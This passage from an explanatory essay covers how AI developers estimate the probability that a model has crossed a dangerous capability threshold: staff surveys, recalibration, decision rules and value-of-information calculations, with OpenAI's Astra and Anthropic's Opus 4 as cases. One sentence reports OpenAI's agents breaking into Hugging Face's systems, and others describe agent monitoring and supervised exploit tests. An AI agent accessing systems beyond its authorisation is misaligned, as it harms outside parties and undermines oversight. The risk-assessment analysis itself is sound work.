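The panel shows that people in the AI industry broadly agree with other experts, but it doesn't show whether the people who build the most advanced systems do. Only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for the five leading companies. If those 20 differed from everyone else by a full standard deviation, a large gap, and the other 56 didn't differ at all, the industry average would move by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. With groups this size, a comparison on a single question would miss a difference that small more often than not.

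### What an outside interviewer could fix

Some problems with staff surveys are easy to fix. METR recommends letting participants give any percentage, using neutral wording, and stating how long participants had used the model. Redwood Research suggests that a third party use the same method to survey employees and managers at several companies. An outsider could also follow up with everyone, or with equal numbers from each side.

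Survey design can only partly protect honest reporting. Anthropic could identify the five people whose answers implied more risk and contact them directly. An outside interviewer could keep names from the employer, which would help an employee who worried about her career. But she would still have her shares in the company and her wish to believe that her work is safe. A forecaster can't simply adjust for these interests, because they don't all bias answers in the same direction. A low answer may spare the company the cost of stronger safeguards, while a high one may impress customers and investors.

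Reducing the consequences of an answer may work better. Anthropic's framework required a report on sabotage risks for any model above the threshold. When Anthropic released Opus 4.5, it promised to write this report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. Staff could then say that such a model had crossed the threshold without creating this extra work for the company.

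An outsider could also track how well calibrated the staff are, because forecasts about the next three months can soon be checked. The period covered by the forecasts about Opus 4.6 ended in the spring of 2026. Anthropic could publish how such forecasts turned out, although a fair test would require somebody to spend the three months improving the old model's scaffolding, even after a newer model had arrived.

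METR wants larger samples, but surveying more staff at the same developer may add little information, because they read the same internal results and hear the same stories about what a model did last week. Staff from other companies would bring different experience, but a developer is unlikely to let its rivals use an unreleased model. Independent evaluators are a more realistic source of different opinions.

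Choosing which staff to survey involves a trade-off. Anthropic worried that heavy users might have work that is unusually easy to automate, but recognised that people who rarely use a model can't judge it well. Redwood's author would rather hear from employees who have thought carefully about uplift than from a representative sample. A survey could report the two groups separately. But no method of sampling staff can correct for who joins an AI company and stays, because someone who expects AI progress to stall soon is less likely to do either.

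Double counting can also only partly be fixed, because staff have often seen the test results before they give an estimate. An outsider could ask them for probabilities before the tests begin, or for likelihoods instead, such as how often a model able to replace a researcher would fail a particular task. But staff use the model while developing it, and nobody can remove that experience from their answers. The Responsible Scaling Officer's judgement of Mythos Preview came partly from talking to employees, so it was not independent of the staff survey.

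An outside reviewer needs independence too. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. Anthropic allowed a critical review to appear without redactions. METR was also free to say publicly that the review was under way, so people could have noticed if it was never published. METR wants future agreements to let a developer remove sensitive details but not block a whole review.

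## What can be done when the assumptions fail?

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

A forecaster could give up on probabilities altogether if experts' errors are correlated, their calibration is unknown and the thresholds are vague. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should do this for forecasts of human extinction caused by AI. They think a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic only with similar past cases, a reliable theory, or personal judgement backed by a good track record.

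In their view, none of these works for extinction. No past event is similar enough. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Personal judgements also vary widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

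A good forecasting record doesn't help much either, because it is little evidence of how someone handles very small probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one of them never goes below 1%. They calculate that if the two forecast different events, it would take around 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher under the logarithmic score. If they answered the same questions, much of the luck would cancel out and about 100,000 would be enough, but that is still far more than anyone could ask about catastrophes.

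The problem is much smaller for larger probabilities. Suppose one forecaster gives 2% to each of 30 independent events, another gives 20%, and one of the two forecasters is right. That forecaster has at least a 95% chance of getting the better score. Forecasts of whether the next model will cross a capability threshold usually involve these larger probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI milestones, and say that even extinction forecasts may be useful to companies. A developer can therefore accept their argument and still use probabilities to decide when to strengthen its safeguards.

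Their objection is partly political. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and that an unexplained number doesn't provide one. Another difficulty is deep uncertainty, which Jackson and colleagues describe as dispute over both how a catastrophe could happen and the values of the key quantities. A forecaster can't apply Bayes' rule without taking a position on both.

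The usual reply is that every decision implies some probability, even if nobody states it. A government that declines to spend $1 billion to prevent a $100 billion loss is acting as if the chance of that loss were below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader answered that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it.

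The reply is correct, but it doesn't make anyone's estimate more reliable. It also shows less than it seems to, because a decision implies only that the probability is above or below some level. That can still be useful, because a forecaster who can't defend an exact probability may be able to defend the claim that it is above or below that level.

### Repairing the estimates

A forecaster can partly correct for each failed assumption. Recalibration adjusts experts' new estimates using their record on old ones. Suppose experts gave a 20% chance to each of 30 past events, and 12 of them (40%) happened. The experts gave odds of 1 to 4 when the right odds were 2 to 3, so the forecaster could multiply their future odds by 8/3. A new estimate of 5% would become about 12%.

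Thirty events are too few to estimate the multiplier precisely. Even if the events were independent, the true frequency could plausibly be anywhere from 25% to 58%, which puts the multiplier between 1.3 and 5.5. Recalibration also assumes that the new question resembles the old ones. A correction learned from the virology test would have made experts' forecasts of the laboratory trial worse.

When the evidence is doubtful, the forecaster can move its likelihood ratio closer to 1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had learned about some of these flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different one, and used that instead.

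In the earlier example, 90% of models above the threshold pass the test, as do 30% of those below it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the test is contaminated, and that if it is, 90% of models on either side of the threshold pass. Models below the threshold then pass 60% of the time overall, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 3 and raises a 20% probability to 27% instead of 43%.

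How much to discount a test result should depend on the reason for doubting it. Contamination mainly weakens the evidence from a pass, whereas a badly run test mainly weakens the evidence from a failure. Shrinking every likelihood ratio by the same amount discards good evidence along with bad. Discounting also gives a developer a respectable way to dismiss an unwelcome result, unless it sets the discount in advance. Collecting better evidence avoids the problem. For example, OpenAI built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than the previous model.

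A forecaster can discount for dependence with the earlier formula for the effective number of experts. If five passes each have a likelihood ratio of 3 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they raise a 20% probability to 61%, whereas independent passes would raise it to 98%. But the forecaster usually has to guess the correlation, and a guess of 0.2 would give 84%.

When several models of AI progress disagree, the forecaster can average their forecasts, giving more weight to the models that predicted past results well. Suppose model A puts the chance of a crossing next year at 10% and model B puts it at 40%. They start with equal weight, and last year's results had a probability of 20% under A and 50% under B. The weights become 2/7 and 5/7, and the average forecast rises from 25% to 31%.

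The method shifts weight towards whichever model has predicted best, even if all of them are bad. If B predicted equally well for three more years, it would have 97.5% of the weight. That would be far too much if a single surge in AI progress explained the results in all four years. Past accuracy also can't distinguish between models that predict the same benchmark scores but assume different minimum scores for a dangerous system.

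### A range of priors and a rule for acting

The forecaster can also leave the disagreement unresolved and check whether it matters. Suppose a panel's priors run from 2% to 20%, and the members agree that a new test result has a likelihood ratio of 5. The lowest prior rises from odds of 2/98 to 10/98, or 9%, and the highest rises from odds of 1/4 to 5/4, or 56%. The posteriors cover a wider range than the priors, so the panel may seem to have made no progress.

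Whether it has depends on the decision. A risk researcher commenting on a post by the AI critic Gary Marcus recommends fixing the threshold for action first, because the probability matters only for particular decisions. Weather forecasters have a simple rule for this, which *Predictability and economic value* traces back to the early twentieth century. Let C be the cost of a precaution, such as gritting a road, and L the loss it would prevent if the bad event happened. Taking the precaution costs C. Going without it costs L with probability p, or pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when:

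p > C / L

The table applies the rule to the panel for a cheap precaution, which costs 5% of the loss it would prevent, and an expensive one, which costs 25%.

| Prior | Posterior | Take the cheap precaution? | Take the expensive one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9% | Only after the evidence | No |
| 4% | 17% | Only after the evidence | No |
| 10% | 36% | Before and after | Only after the evidence |
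| 20% | 56% | Before and after | Only after the evidence |

Before the evidence, the panel disagrees about whether to take the cheap precaution. Afterwards, anyone whose prior was above about 1% should take it, so the members all agree and no longer need to settle who was right. The same evidence creates disagreement about the expensive precaution, which nobody would have taken before but half the panel would take now.

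Using a range of priors also has drawbacks. Someone has to choose the range, and if it leaves out the sincere sceptics, agreement across it would be worthless. A range from 0 to 100% would be useless, because it stays the same whatever the evidence. The members may also dispute the likelihood ratio. If some of them put it at 2 instead of 5, a 2% prior rises only to 3.9%, and the panel still disagrees about the cheap precaution.

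When the possible loss L is enormous, C/L is close to zero, so the decision rule justifies almost any precaution even if the loss is very unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal punishment is reason enough to believe in God. The rule works better for precautions with limited costs and benefits, such as delaying a release by a month. L should include only the loss that the precaution would prevent, which may be a small part of the total loss in a catastrophe.

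### When is another test worth paying for?

Suppose the expensive precaution costs $100 million and would prevent a $400 million loss. A panel member whose estimate is 9% would go without it, with an expected loss of $37 million, while a member whose estimate is 56% would pay for it. Before arguing further, they could consider how much another test would be worth to each of them.

The ordinary test in the table is the one from the earlier examples. The stronger test passes 90% of models over the threshold but only 5% of the others.

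| | Member at 9% | Member at 56% |
|---|---|---|
| After passing or failing the ordinary test | 23% or 1% | 79% or 15% |
| Value of the ordinary test | Nothing | $14 million |
| After passing or failing the stronger test | 65% or 1% | 96% or 12% |
| Value of the stronger test | $20 million | $26 million |
| Value of knowing for certain | $28 million | $44 million |

In this calculation, a test has value only if some result would change the decision. The ordinary test has no value for the first member because even a pass would leave her estimate at 23%, just below the 25% at which she would act.

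The stronger test could change her mind. She thinks the model has a 12.9% chance of passing. If it passes, she would spend $100 million on the precaution, at an average cost of $12.9 million. She also sees a 0.9% chance that the model is over the threshold but fails, which adds $3.7 million. The total is about $17 million, compared with $37 million without the test, so the test saves her about $20 million on average.

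Both members should pay for the stronger test, which would settle their dispute. Both would take the precaution after a pass, and neither would after a failure. If no such test exists, they could compare the average cost of each choice if it is the wrong one. Taking the precaution wastes $63 million on average if the right probability is 9%, while going without it costs an extra $122 million on average if the right probability is 56%. The comparison favours the precaution here, but this method lets the most extreme member of a panel control the decision.

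These values do not account for the time that testing takes. If the harm could happen during testing, the developer may need temporary precautions, and their cost reduces the value of the test.

### What does "cannot rule out" imply?

OpenAI combined temporary precautions with further testing in the weeks before it designated Astra Critical for cybersecurity. It said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that level, relying on expert assessments and on evaluations from the previous few days. It introduced stricter security, began monitoring all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

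Taken literally, "cannot rule out" implies only a probability above zero, which is true of almost any model. But if OpenAI followed the decision rule when it took precautions, it must have thought the probability was higher than the cost of the precautions divided by the loss they would prevent.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports some of what these precautions require. It estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use being monitored. It also describes a two-week pause in some training, though the pause was partly a response to a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

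The loss prevented is much harder to estimate. Suppose the precautions cost $500 million and, if Astra was Critical, would have removed a 1% chance of $200 billion in damage. They would then have prevented an average loss of $2 billion, so OpenAI should have acted if the probability that Astra was Critical was above 25%. If the chance of damage was 10% instead, the threshold would be 2.5%. These figures are invented, but they show that the decision alone reveals little about OpenAI's probability, since it could have taken the same precautions at 3% or at 80%.

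OpenAI's announcements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September don't give a probability that Astra was Critical. The system card's cybersecurity assessment reports test results and a conclusion, but no probability. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much OpenAI learned between the announcements. If OpenAI was 95% sure by September, the new evidence would have a likelihood ratio of about 170 if it had started at 10%, but only about 13 if it had started at 60%.

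Some of that evidence came from directly testing the ability that the threshold concerns. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra found previously unknown flaws in a browser and used them to run its own code outside the browser's protections. This took 29 hours on a version that lacked some of the usual defences, and adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. A model below the threshold would be unlikely to do both, although two targets are not quite the "many" that the definition requires.

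Irregular, an outside security firm, got less alarming results. Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in one of Irregular's test suites, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Suppose a Critical model would solve each of those seven challenges 20% of the time and a lesser model 2% of the time. If the challenges are independent, seven failures have a likelihood ratio of about 0.24 and would lower a 95% probability to 82%. That probability would still justify safeguards unless their cost was most of the loss they would prevent.

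The evidence was weaker in biology, where OpenAI treated Astra as High "precautionarily". Astra exceeded OpenAI's marks on three of four tests, but OpenAI thinks two of those three may have become too easy to be informative. On the other two tests, Astra scored 56% on virology troubleshooting, above the mark of 31%, and 41% on correcting laboratory protocols, below the mark of 54%. If these tests were as informative as the ordinary test above, their combined likelihood ratio would be 3 × 1/7, or 0.43, which would lower a 20% probability to about 10%. Keeping the safeguards would still make sense if they cost less than 10% of the loss they prevent. OpenAI also had other evidence, including earlier laboratory studies, and said that more such studies might change its conclusion.

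OpenAI's scores already included some caution. Astra declined to answer many of the questions, and OpenAI also calculated scores that count every refusal as a correct answer. On one of the two tests that may now be too easy, this raised the score from 63% to 90%, past the 80% mark. Such an upper limit is useful for ruling out a danger, but a forecaster who treats it as the model's actual score will overestimate the probability. It is better to estimate the probability as accurately as possible and allow for caution in C/L, where people can see how much has been added.

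### Anthropic's decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, a stricter set of safeguards against model theft and against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed these safeguards, but said it could not rule this out because the model had done clearly better than its predecessor on important tests. It didn't give a probability in its announcement either.

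Anthropic's policy explicitly required the stricter standard if a model reached the threshold or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. Uncertainty alone could therefore trigger the safeguards. The policy didn't specify how low the probability had to be before a model counted as "sufficiently far below".

Anthropic had also begun working on the ASL-3 safeguards earlier, when it judged that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need them but expected a later one might. OpenAI, by contrast, had to pause work on Astra until it met the new requirements. Preparation reduces the cost of acting, so it lowers the probability at which acting makes sense. If it cuts the cost from 5% of the loss to 2%, a developer can act on much weaker evidence. Anthropic also said it might remove the protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold.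 Being able to reverse a precaution also lowers its expected cost.

### What would publishing a probability change?

A published probability would be most useful to people who have more or less to lose than the developer. A software company that can easily bring forward a security review might act at 2%, while a bank that would have to take its payment system offline might wait for 40%. Neither can tell from the phrase "cannot rule out" whether the probability is high enough to act on.

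Intelligence agencies have faced this problem for decades. The CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes the analyst's duty as deciding how likely an event is, then choosing words that convey exactly that judgement. A developer that chooses the wording first may never decide how likely the event is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2012), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence*, drew on nearly 400 declassified American intelligence estimates and argued that analysts should aim to assess uncertainty, because they often can't remove it.

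The National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers, distinguishes the probability of an event from the analyst's confidence in that probability. A 20% estimate based on dozens of tests should change less after one surprising result than a 20% guess. A developer could convey both by publishing a range and the results that would change it. In August, for example, OpenAI could have said the probability was between 10% and 40%, and that a successful attack on a hardened browser would raise it above 80%. Outsiders could then have checked whether OpenAI revised its estimate as it said it would.

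OpenAI could collect some of the missing numbers from experts it already consults. It surveyed 14 outside experts to help set provisional marks for three new biology tests related to the Critical level. It could also ask them to estimate the likelihoods, meaning how often models above and below that level would exceed each mark.

A precise number can also make a weak argument look stronger than it is. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how confident a developer could be in part of an argument that its model was safe from misuse in cyberattacks. For that part to hold, seven components all had to be true. Assuming the components were independent, they found that 95% confidence in all seven required 99.3% confidence in each. With 95% confidence in each, confidence in all seven would be only 70%. They doubted that developers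 could reach such high confidence, but found that trying to estimate it could still improve the argument.

Publication would also give developers a reason to understate risk. If a developer must add safeguards at 5%, it has a reason to publish 4%. Touzet and colleagues suggest having independent experts audit the developer's risk estimates and a regulator compare them with limits set in advance, which would make understating risk harder.

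Developers may also worry that people will ignore their warnings after a few false alarms. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, extend the weather forecasters' rule to warnings that people obey only some of the time. If the share who obey is fixed, the best probability at which to issue a warning is still C/L, because a warning that someone ignores doesn't change their costs or losses. If false alarms reduce that share, waiting for a higher probability can be better. Publishing the probability could limit this reduction, since people who hear "20%" know that four out of five such warnings should be false alarms.
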